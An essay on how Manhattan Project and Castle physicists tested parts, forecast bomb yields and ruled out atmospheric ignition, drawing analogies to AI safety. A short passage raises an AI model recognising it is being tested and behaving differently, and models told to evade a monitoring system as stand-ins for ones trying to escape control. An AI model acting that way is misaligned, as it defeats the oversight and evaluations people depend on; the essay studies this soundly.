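On 20 July 1944 Oppenheimer told the laboratory's administrative board to give implosion "all possible priority". By mid-August he had created two new divisions for it. One, under the physicist Robert Bacher, studied the implosion and the plutonium core. The other, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the explosives.

An implosion can assemble a bomb much faster than a gun can, but only if it squeezes the core evenly. A detonation normally spreads outwards from the point where it starts, but the designers needed one that closed in on the core from every side at once. At first they hoped that setting off the explosive at several evenly spaced points would make the squeeze even enough. Their tests began on 4 July 1943, when they detonated TNT around hollow steel cylinders in a dry gully. Later photographs of collapsing cylinders showed jets of metal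 shooting ahead of the rest. Some people suspected that the jets were optical illusions until photographs of collapsing hemispheres confirmed that they were real.

The laboratory eventually solved the problem by surrounding the core with explosive lenses. Each lens combined explosives that detonate at different speeds, so that part of the wave lagged behind and its front curved inwards. All the lenses had to start detonating at almost the same instant, and commercial detonators were not consistent enough. The laboratory fired its first lens test in November 1944. According to Carr, it carried out hundreds of implosion experiments in late 1944 and the spring of 1945. In eighteen months the explosives division made some 20,000 castings good enough for experiments and rejected many more.

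Since no instrument could show everything that happened inside an implosion, the physicists used several methods with different weaknesses:

- They put radioactive lanthanum at the centre of a metal sphere and measured how much less of its radiation escaped as the metal became denser. At first the observers sat in sealed army tanks, because they did not know how badly the explosions would contaminate the site.
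- They used a betatron, another kind of accelerator, to take shadow pictures through a test sphere between two bomb-proof buildings.
- They surrounded the sphere with a magnetic field and a coil. The moving metal disturbed the field, and the current in the coil revealed its speed. Of these methods, only this one worked on a complete full-sized assembly.
- They placed metal pins at known distances and recorded when the moving metal touched them.

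Shortly before Trinity, the theorists compared these results with their latest calculations, which they had run on IBM punched-card machines. The measured densities and shock-wave speeds were somewhat lower than predicted. The speeds of the metal measured with pins agreed with theory, but those measured by the magnetic method were lower. After checking their assumptions and the possible experimental errors, the theorists lowered their predictions slightly and concluded that the bomb would perform much as they had expected.

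A few parts were hard to test. The initiator, a small device at the centre, had to release a burst of neutrons when the shock wave arrived. Its designers imitated the conditions inside the bomb as closely as they could, but only a working bomb could fully reproduce them. The designers were able to make the firing circuit easier to test. In experiments, the team had often used a switch closed by an explosive charge. It worked well, but testing a switch destroyed it, so the designers chose an electronic one for the bomb. However, deliveries were late, and they could test only a few of the finished firing units before the bombing of Nagasaki.

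### The rehearsals

On 7 May 1945 the laboratory rehearsed the Trinity test by detonating about 100 tons of TNT on a wooden tower in the desert. The rehearsal tested the instruments and the organisation, without a bomb. A stray electrical signal set off the explosion a quarter of a second early, and some data were lost. The team had placed tubes of dissolved radioactive material from Hanford among the explosives to see where the material would go. The head of radiation safety estimated that 98 per cent of it went up in the cloud, far more than anyone had predicted.

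The physicist Edward Creutz led a closer rehearsal on 14 July, two days before Trinity, when his team imploded a complete copy of the device without its plutonium. There were hardly enough good explosive castings for both the copy and the Trinity device, so Kistiakowsky spent most of a night opening the air pockets in faulty ones with a dentist's drill and filling them with molten explosive.

The first results suggested that the implosion had been too weak to set off a nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, rechecked the data within hours and concluded that Trinity would probably work. Kistiakowsky offered to bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that his explosives would work. This is Carr's account, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Trinity Test* (2014), Creutz's device failed to detonate at all because the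 practice equipment had worn out. *Trinity Test* also attributes the failure that day of a firing unit built by the chemist Donald Hornig to worn-out practice equipment. Carr's version seems more likely, because a device that never detonated would have given Bethe little data to reconsider.

On an online forum, one commenter brought up this rehearsal without plutonium in a discussion about getting technical projects right the first time. Another replied that the idea was smart but one trial was not enough. He argued that the bomb had so many variables that it still had at least a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that robots would have had to build and implode several hundred complete devices to improve the odds.

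He would be right if the only evidence about the bomb were how many times a complete one had worked. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a device fails less than 10 per cent of the time, and about 300 to be equally confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

Tests of parts can do better than this, as the fuse for both bombs shows. The laboratory wanted less than one chance in ten thousand that the fuse would fail to fire the bomb near the planned height. The fuse had four radar sets, and any two were enough. If each set failed 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of fewer than two working would be about four in a million. Engineers can establish a 1 per cent failure rate by testing many radar sets, without dropping a bomb.

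This argument's weak point is its assumption that the four sets would fail independently. A shared design flaw or a wiring mistake like the one in Utah could disable all four. Rehearsing the whole assembly is one way to find such faults, and the commenter's worry is sound on this point. His figure of 10 per cent is a guess, but most of the laboratory's leaders also thought that the implosion bomb needed a full-scale test.

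### What only the whole bomb could show

Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, explained that the step from experiments and theory to a practical weapon was enormous. His colleagues called an experiment differential if it measured a single quantity, such as the chance that a neutron splits a nucleus, and integral if many quantities acted together, as in the Water Boiler reactor. Integral experiments could reveal mistakes in how the theorists had combined their numbers, but none reproduced the heat and pressure of a nuclear explosion.

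The bomb's efficiency, the share of its plutonium that would fission, depended on those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues write that nobody could check the theory of efficiency as a whole before the first test. The theorists knew that radiation would affect the explosion and might greatly increase its yield. They could not calculate the effect reliably, so they left it out, and their forecast was too low.

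By March 1945 the laboratory worried much more about a partial success it could not explain than about a complete dud. It had ordered Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel, so that it could recover the plutonium if only the ordinary explosives went off. It decided not to use the vessel, partly because a dud now seemed very unlikely and partly because Jumbo would have obstructed the measurements. Tests of the parts had given good reason to expect an explosion but much less basis for predicting its size.

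Testing the parts separately worked because the designers knew the sequence of events that led to the explosion. They could specify what each part had to do, test whether the part did it, and use physics to calculate what would happen if every part worked.

### Whether an AI system has parts like these

Developers can test some parts of an AI system in this way, such as the chips, training software, access controls and shutdown mechanism. Engineers can specify what each should do. The trained network is harder to divide up. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody can yet list a set of internal components and show that the system will be aligned if each one works. Evaluations mostly test the whole system on sample tasks, so they are closer to the test drops in Utah than to measurements of nuclear constants.

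The engineers at Los Alamos knew which results from the 20-millimetre guns would carry over to a larger gun, and that those on the heat treatment of steel would not. AI developers can test small models in a similar way, but they have no comparable rule for whether a larger model will pursue the same aims.

Another difficulty is that what is tested may differ from what is later used. Segrè's group measured the right property for the plutonium gun, but its first samples were not the reactor-made plutonium that the gun would use. An AI system under test may likewise differ from the system that people later use, perhaps because it has less power to act or can tell that it is being tested. Segrè could detect the difference by putting reactor-made plutonium under the same counter, but an AI developer may not know which difference to look for.

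Testing the safeguards around a model is more promising. A developer can instruct a model to try to get past a monitoring system and count how often it succeeds. The model stands in for one that would do this for its own purposes, as ordinary uranium stood in for uranium-235. The engineers could rely on their substitute because they knew the two kinds of uranium were mechanically almost identical. Nobody has equally good grounds for thinking that a model told to misbehave will use the same methods as one that is really trying to escape control, or try as hard.

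## Predicted and measured yields of full-scale tests

In July 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos thought the Trinity device would most probably explode with the force of 4,000 tons of TNT. It released roughly six times as much energy. In 1954 Castle Bravo, the largest US nuclear test, released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected and dropped radioactive dust on inhabited islands. Both devices worked on the first attempt, which shows that a bomb can do so even when its designers have forecast its yield badly.

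### The official estimate and the betting pool

Los Alamos used several forecasts for Trinity at once. According to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, a chapter from a history of the laboratory, the team planned its experiments for a yield between 100 and 10,000 tons and its safety arrangements for up to 20,000. On 10 July, six days before the test, it still put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. The chapter calls the estimates conservative, meaning low, but a conservative safety plan has to assume a high yield, which is why the team used the separate figure of 20,000 tons.

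The yield forecast was in effect a forecast of how much of the plutonium would fission. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate that amount. The core contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and each fission releases 188 million electronvolts, so a kiloton takes about 55 grams. Of the established total of 21 kilotons, plutonium supplied about 14.5 and the surrounding shell of natural uranium supplied the rest. About 800 grams of plutonium, or 13 per cent of the core, must therefore have fissioned. If the shell had contributed the same share of a 4-kiloton explosion, 2.5 per cent of the core would have fissioned.

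People who doubt that the designers understood the bomb usually cite the betting pool on the Trinity test's yield. James Conant described the pool the day after the test, in notes that the National Security Archive published as *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. He wrote that the guesses ran from zero, by "a few pessimists", to 18,000 tons, with perhaps one at 50,000. His own figure was 4,400 tons, but he never signed up. The Los Alamos history lists Edward Teller's bet of around 45,000 tons as the highest. Oppenheimer reputedly chose 200 tons, though some accounts say 300. Kistiakowsky bet on about 1,000 tons. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls that he was sure of his explosives but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield.

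Isidor Rabi, a consultant to the project, won with 18,000 tons. He had arrived late and picked that number only because other people had taken all the low ones.

The pool, set up by scientists not directly involved in the test, is poor evidence of what anyone believed. Rabi's winning bet doesn't show special foresight, and Oppenheimer's low bet doesn't prove that he expected a near-dud. Conant wrote that everyone felt confident the bomb would explode. But at a meeting just before the test, Hans Bethe reviewed everything the laboratory knew and didn't know about the bomb, and the physicist Frederick Reines came away feeling that "we didn't know anything".

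The estimate of 4,000 tons is a fairer test of the designers' knowledge, and it was badly wrong.

### How large the explosion was

Scientists at Trinity had to infer the yield from indirect measurements. Conant records that Oppenheimer arrived within about ten minutes and announced 2,100 tons, to great scepticism. He had misconverted a blast measurement, and the corrected figure was 7,000 tons. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) puts this at about 40 per cent of the modern value and treats it as a lower bound, which was enough to show that the test had succeeded. By noon the best estimate was between 10,000 and 15,000 tons.

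A more reliable method was to collect sand that the explosion had melted into glass and compare the fission products in it with the leftover plutonium. This and other methods gave an official yield of 18.6 kilotons in 1945. The government raised the figure to 21 in 1963, and a Los Alamos team arrived at 24.8, plus or minus 2, in 2021. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) explains the team's method. Fission produces short-lived isotopes of zirconium that decay into stable molybdenum, so the explosion left the glass with an excess of certain molybdenum isotopes. The team measured this excess, which was a few hundredths of a per cent.

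Norman and his co-authors used a simpler method on four pieces of glass bought from a dealer and got 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. They regard this as the yield of the plutonium core alone, so it does not contradict the higher totals. They assumed that caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass in equal proportions, which they say made their figure too low.

The official forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 4.7, 5.3 or 6.2, depending on which estimate of the yield is used. By the newest estimate, the explosion was larger than even the safety arrangements had allowed for.

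### Why the uranium bomb was easier to predict

Before Trinity, scientists expected the uranium bomb to be more powerful than the plutonium bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2020) that they expected the uranium bomb to yield at least 5 kilotons and probably about 15, and guessed that the plutonium bomb would yield between a few hundred tons and 5 kilotons. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima yielded about 13 kilotons, close to the forecast.

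The gun-type uranium bomb did not compress its core, so physicists could measure the starting conditions in advance. An implosion increases the density of the core, and the critical mass falls with the square of the density. If the explosives make a core 10 per cent denser than expected, the effect on criticality is like adding 21 per cent more plutonium. The theory of efficiency was uncertain for both bombs, but the designers of the plutonium bomb were also unsure of the starting conditions.

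One full-scale test removed much of this uncertainty. A week after Trinity, Oppenheimer told the officers preparing the attacks to ignore the small possibility that the uranium bomb would underperform. He gave the first plutonium bomb a 12 per cent chance of a "less than optimal" explosion, including a 6 per cent chance of a yield below 5,000 tons and a 2 per cent chance of one below 1,000. A reader of Wellerstein's post suggests that these are the odds of a stray neutron starting the reaction too early, which is plausible because physicists already knew how to calculate such odds. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki then yielded 21 kilotons, the same as the established figure for Trinity. The designers could now predict the yield of a plutonium bomb, but they relied on a measurement of an almost identical one.

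The project also had plenty of room for error. In May 1944 it had set the minimum yield for a usable weapon at 1,000 tons. Trinity could have yielded a quarter of the official forecast and still met that minimum, so its success is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

### What the designers of Castle Bravo expected

The United States exploded Ivy Mike, a thermonuclear (hydrogen) device with a yield of about 10.5 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), on 1 November 1952, before Bravo. Some accounts, including *Which Future?* by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), nevertheless describe Bravo as the first full-scale test of a thermonuclear bomb. Mike weighed 82 tons and needed a small chemical plant to supply its liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen (Warrior Maven, *The Lithium Blues*), so one could object that it was hardly a bomb. But Bravo was not a weapon either. *Castle Bravo*,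 a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), describes it as an experiment to collect data for later designs.

Bravo was the first American test of a dry fusion fuel, lithium deuteride, which made hydrogen bombs much easier to carry. The device weighed about 10 tons. It exploded on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 and yielded 15 megatons.

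Most accounts give the expected yield as about 6 megatons, though Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) has 6 to 7. A declassified fallout forecast, in a collection published by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, gives a most probable yield of 3 to 5 megatons and an upper limit of about 8. (The test's name is illegible, but the context points to Bravo.)

The sources disagree more seriously about whether anyone had thought 15 megatons possible. Nuclear Secrecy Blog gives the maximum prediction as 6 megatons, and Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 8. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked from the test organisation's records, write that 15 was "not a total surprise". William Ogle, the head of the scientific group, had asked Los Alamos for the largest yield he should allow for in safety planning. The designers sent him a figure on 18 February, and the actual yield did not exceed it. Ogle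 had already told his staff to keep aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

Both versions may be true if different groups used different limits. The organisers' policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment only against the most probable one. But if the fallout forecasters used a limit of 8 megatons, the forecasts that mattered most to the islanders did not follow this policy.

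### The lithium explanation

The usual explanation for the extra yield concerns the two natural forms of lithium, and it goes as follows:

1. A fission explosion sets off the device and fills the fuel with neutrons.
2. A neutron splits a nucleus of lithium-6 into helium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen.
3. The tritium fuses with deuterium, which releases a great deal of energy and a very fast neutron.
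4. The designers counted only on lithium-6, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium. They assumed that the remaining 60 per cent, lithium-7, would do nothing.
5. Fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7. Each time this produced tritium and a slower neutron, which could then make more tritium from lithium-6. The device therefore had far more fuel than its designers had thought.

In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, where the story also appears in internal documents. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. On the day of the Bravo test, a journal published a Los Alamos physicist's estimate that fast neutrons made tritium from lithium-7 with a cross section of 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn, the unit used earlier for xenon). The estimate covered only one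 of the possible routes. By July the laboratory had raised its estimate to 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302 millibarns.

But when Los Alamos physicists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. They asked the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the error may have come from the equations of state, which describe how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, but they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

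Two laboratories have now checked whether underestimating lithium-7 led the designers to underestimate the yield, and found the connection weak. Their conclusion is more convincing than the traditional story. The designers made both mistakes, but that doesn't show that the first caused the second. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, though, because the details are in an internal report and the codes depend on data from past tests.

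### The fallout

Fallout from Bravo reached the nearest inhabited atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of its own military personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but it did not remove the people of Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the test. Some islands remained uninhabitable for years.

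The fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, who were 14 miles outside the official danger area. That area was meant to keep spies away and had little to do with radiation. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation in 1955, but the exposed Marshall Islanders received nothing until the mid-1960s. Public anger helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

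Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if Bravo's yield had matched the prediction. The cloud from Castle Union, a 7-megaton test the following month, was similar to Bravo's. It rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across within ten minutes. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the official account that the wind changed unexpectedly. The wind differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error, though in an unlucky direction.

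The location of the test mattered more, because Bravo exploded on a reef and threw up coral debris that soon fell back to earth. The organisers had developed a way of exploding devices on barges, partly to reduce this kind of fallout, and used it for four of the six Castle tests. They put Bravo on land because they wanted detailed measurements, which needed long pipes running from the device to a recording bunker.

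A better forecast of the yield would have reduced the harm but not prevented it. A declassified paper published by ICAAD says the debris spread over a much larger area than the forecasters had thought possible because the yield was higher than predicted, but it also calls the lack of fallout data from earlier explosions of that size "a serious handicap".

### The forecasts compared

The table uses the 2021 figure for Trinity. A ratio above 1 means that the explosion was larger than the forecast.

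| Test or attack | Forecast | Measured yield | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, most probable yield | 4 kt | 24.8 kt | 6.2 |
| Trinity, top of the range for experiments | 10 kt | 24.8 kt | 2.5 |
| Trinity, limit for safety arrangements | 20 kt | 24.8 kt | 1.2 |
| Hiroshima, probable yield | 15 kt | 13 kt | 0.9 |
| Bravo, usual figure for the expected yield | 6 Mt | 15 Mt | 2.5 |
| Bravo, upper limit in the fallout forecast | 8 Mt | 15 Mt | 1.9 |

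The errors went in both directions, so designers could not have corrected their forecasts by multiplying them all by the same number. According to the hobby site Sonicbomb, Koon, a test in the Castle series, yielded far less than predicted, while two other devices in the series yielded more than twice their predictions. One was Bravo, and the other was probably Romeo, which *The Black Hole Case* (2009) also describes as a runaway.

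The organisers learned quickly from the results. After Koon failed, they saw that a related device would not work either and cancelled its test. They also cancelled the test of another device, already assembled on site, which might have produced the largest American explosion. Bravo's success had made the device's design obsolete, so they saw too little reason to set it off.

### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the size

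These errors weaken the claim that the designers could predict test results accurately, but how much depends on the kind of error. At Trinity, the designers understood the mechanism but mispredicted the yield. The implosion squeezed the core and the chain reaction followed, as planned. They had knowingly left the effect of radiation out of their calculations.

A sixfold error is also easier to make than it sounds, because a chain reaction grows exponentially. If the number of fissions doubles with each generation, fewer than three extra generations multiply the total by six. Real bombs are more complicated, but a slight mistake about when the core will fly apart can still make the predicted yield badly wrong.

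This is consistent with Barak's claim that physicists could estimate the bomb's power to within an order of magnitude. It fits less well with Yudkowsky's praise for "precise prediction", because the planners used a range of 100 to 10,000 tons and the result was still outside it.

If the usual explanation of Bravo were right, its designers would have made a worse kind of mistake by leaving an important process out of their model. It is worse because people who have left out a process may see no need to widen their predicted range, as they could for a number they knew was uncertain. *The Black Hole Case*, a paper about legal attempts to stop a particle accelerator over fears that it might destroy the world, reports that Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used Bravo as an example of this kind of mistake.

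Bates and Chadwick have removed the best evidence that Bravo's designers missed a process. If the equations of state were to blame, the designers had the right processes and the wrong numbers, as at Trinity. The claim of mastery would still fail, because mastery includes knowing why a device behaves as it does. Seventy years later, with far better computers, their successors at Los Alamos still can't explain why the predicted yield was so low.

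The upper limit dated 18 February reflects better on the designers. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right about it, the designers could not predict the yield accurately but had a fair idea of how wrong they might be.

### Nielsen's argument about dangers latent in nature

Nielsen uses Bravo in a broader argument about superintelligent AI. He accepts the lithium-7 explanation and calls the test a case of outstanding scientists failing to anticipate "a deadly possibility latent in nature". He puts asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer in the same category, as things whose inventors meant well and whose harm people understood too late.

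According to Nielsen, any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern electronics, molecular biology and nuclear weapons. If superintelligent AI greatly speeds up science, it will also speed up the discovery of unknown dangers. Society usually defends itself through laws and institutions, which change much more slowly than science would. Nielsen most fears that AI will find "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are cheap and simple to make and could end humanity.

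Nielsen therefore thinks that AI companies put too much faith in aligning their own models, which he compares to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. His example is Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but Nielsen is almost certain that anyone could undo this by training the model further on such viruses. Even if one company's safeguards held, other organisations would build models without them. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, inspections and alarms, on which the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nielsen wants similar defences against whatever AI may discover, but admits that nobody has a convincing plan for them. He regards an AI system escaping human control as a special case of the problem.

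Bravo is now a weak example for this argument. If lithium-7 mattered little, the test did not reveal the hidden danger that Nielsen describes. The fallout was not an unknown danger either, since the organisers had developed the barges partly to reduce it. Nielsen's argument does not depend on Bravo, since the ozone-destroying gases illustrate it better.

The comparison with matches is more doubtful, because an aligned AI system might help people find a danger early and prepare for it, whereas a match cannot help put out a fire. Nielsen also hopes that AI will increase what he calls the supply of safety. His stronger point is that one well-behaved system does not stop somebody else from building another without safeguards.

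Yudkowsky argues that deep understanding kept Fermi's reactor safe, and that AI developers are in danger because they lack it. Nielsen sees deep understanding as itself a source of danger, because it gives people the power to do harm. Nuclear physics supports both views, since the same knowledge of neutrons allowed Fermi to stop a chain reaction in Chicago and Los Alamos to build a bomb. A better theory of neural networks might likewise help developers control AI systems and also help them, or someone less careful, build more powerful ones.

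## The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

The designers of the Trinity device could use the test to correct any error in their estimate of its yield. But if they had been wrong about whether the explosion would start a nuclear reaction in the air that spread around the world, nobody would have survived to revise the estimate. On this question the project did face a first critical try, and the physicists had to rely on calculation alone. They correctly concluded that the air would not ignite.

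Their argument survives in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it does not record what they knew on the day of the test.

### How air might burn

The physicists were afraid of nuclear fusion, not ordinary fire. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. A nuclear explosion would heat the surrounding air more than anything on Earth had before. If some nuclei in the air fused, and the energy released heated the next layer of air enough for it to fuse too, the reaction would keep going.

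Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, because oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. They also considered hydrogen, in case the heat raised clouds of steam over the oceans, and concluded it could not add much.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore made it their policy to exaggerate the danger wherever their knowledge was doubtful:

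- They gave nitrogen a fusion cross section of 2 barns, which is roughly the physical size of the nuclei. This amounts to assuming that every collision with enough energy leads to fusion.
- They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for a reaction that makes magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. Other likely reactions release less.
- In their first comparison, they assumed that this energy stayed where the reaction had produced it and kept the air hot.

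They compared this gain with the main energy loss, which is radiation. At such temperatures air is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The electrons take energy from the nuclei, and whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off some of that energy as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer.

A nitrogen nucleus gains energy at a rate proportional to nσvQ, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ the cross section, v the speed at which nuclei meet and Q the energy per fusion. The loss per nucleus is also proportional to n, because electrons swerve past more nuclei in denser air. The density n therefore cancels out of the ratio of loss to gain, so compressing the air would not help it burn, and the outcome depends only on temperature.

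Konopinski and his colleagues called this ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It is very large at lower temperatures but falls quickly as the air gets hotter. Its lowest value is about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees.

A factor of 1.6 is a small margin. The same laboratory's forecast for Trinity was too low by a factor of about six, and an error that large in the wrong direction would have eliminated it. The pessimistic assumptions are somewhat reassuring. Later measurements suggest that the cross section never exceeds about 1 barn, which would raise the factor to at least 3.2, but the physicists of the 1940s did not have those measurements.

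### The size of the fireball

The second part of the argument is much stronger. To ignite the atmosphere, the explosion would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, because that is about how far the fast helium nuclei travel in air. They would fly out of a much smaller sphere before giving up their energy.

Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of plutonium releases about 4.7 × 10²⁶ MeV if it all fissions, so heating them would take about 1.3 million kilograms. Little more than 1 kilogram fissioned at Trinity. LA-602 also allows at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy to heat the air in this way, because the rest goes into radiation. Trinity therefore fell short of the energy required by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

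A fusion bomb would waste less of its energy on radiation and was potentially more dangerous. According to the report, though, it would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on a side. Even then another effect would help to put the reaction out. In a large fireball, radiation collides with hot electrons on its way out and carries off some of their energy, so the losses grow as the fireball does. (This is a form of Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered in the 1920s.)

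The abstract of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the last page is more guarded. There the paper acknowledges a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complicated and lacks satisfactory experimental support.

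Ruling out ignition was easier than predicting the bomb's yield. The theorists had to get every important quantity nearly right to predict the yield, but they could rule out ignition with only an upper bound on the energy gained and a lower bound on the energy lost. Both estimates could be very wrong without changing the conclusion if the gap between them was wide enough, and a gap of a hundred million allowed for very large errors.

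### What the physicists knew before Trinity

Popular accounts often get the order of events wrong. For example, HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) says Teller and Konopinski announced the findings of LA-602 six months before the test. The physicists' recollections and a few documents from the time are better evidence.

The question arose in the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to discuss bombs. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, lists Bethe, Teller, Konopinski and five others among those who attended. Bethe gave his account in a 1991 interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Compton, his superior.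 Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was quickly convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too when he returned.

Konopinski and Teller then studied the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos. They apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but it was never published. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, Teller says he and a group of about six people made "very thorough estimates" during the war. He also says Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

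A letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945, three months after the test, is better evidence because it is much earlier. He said there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because "our conclusions were based" then on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to make the hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison, so he may have exaggerated the earlier doubt. Still, the letter confirms that the physicists had reached a conclusion before Trinity and that Teller considered it less secure than it later became.

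In the laboratory's official history, Hawkins likewise reports calculations showing that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, and concludes that "science and common sense" assured the safety of the atmosphere. The basic argument therefore probably existed by July 1945, but the physicists at Trinity may not have had the exact figures, such as the factor of 1.6.

The reason they wrote the argument up in 1946 is not known. A letter that March from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who worked on high pressures, may have prompted it. The Navy was about to explode an atomic bomb under water, and Bridgman worried that it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had taken such a risk on a flimsy argument.

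By the day of the test, the physicists were joking about the atmosphere catching fire, and Fermi offered to take bets on it. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never occurred to him as he watched, and that he was worried about the initiator, which he had helped to design. But the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant had expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere really had caught fire.

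### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from Bethe or Teller. She published it in *The American Weekly* in 1959, based on a conversation with Compton. According to the article, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about "three in one million". Calculation then gave a figure "slightly less", and the work went on.

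Later accounts have changed the number. Horgan and The Guardian (2025) give one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, which is ninety times as high. In *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), the physicist Mano Singham noted the Guardian's error.

Probably no one calculated such a figure. LA-602 contains energies, volumes and a safety factor, but no probability of disaster. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities", because it was impossible. He told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and that Compton went on worrying.

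There is better evidence that Compton was alarmed than that he set a numerical limit on the risk. In his memoir, three years before Buck's article, he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. He set no numerical limit there, but held that nobody should build the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

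Bethe's objection depends on what "probability" means. A physical chance describes how often something happens. Half of a large sample of radioactive nuclei will decay within one half-life, regardless of what anyone believes about them. Singham, answering a reader who thinks that ignition is either possible or not, points out that individual fusions are also random. But a fireball contains so many nuclei that the randomness averages out, and the energy losses exceed the gains every time. Repeating Trinity a million times would not have ignited the air once, so Bethe was right that the physical chance was zero.

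A degree of belief describes how confident a person should be, given what they know. Teller uses probability in this sense when he recalls that later measurements at Oak Ridge and calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood raised "our assurance" from "one in a million" to one in many trillions. Only the physicists' knowledge of nitrogen had changed. Anyone deciding whether to explode the bomb in July 1945 could use only what was known then, and three in a million is a meaningful number for that purpose, whether or not Compton had grounds for it.

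Later work has left little doubt that the atmosphere would not ignite. In 1979 Wood and Thomas Weaver, of the Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take to set off a nuclear reaction that kept spreading. They found that the atmosphere could not sustain one under any circumstances. The oceans could do so only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and if a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited them.

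### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg developed this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), mainly with particle accelerators in mind. An expert who reports a tiny probability of disaster is reporting the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

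risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

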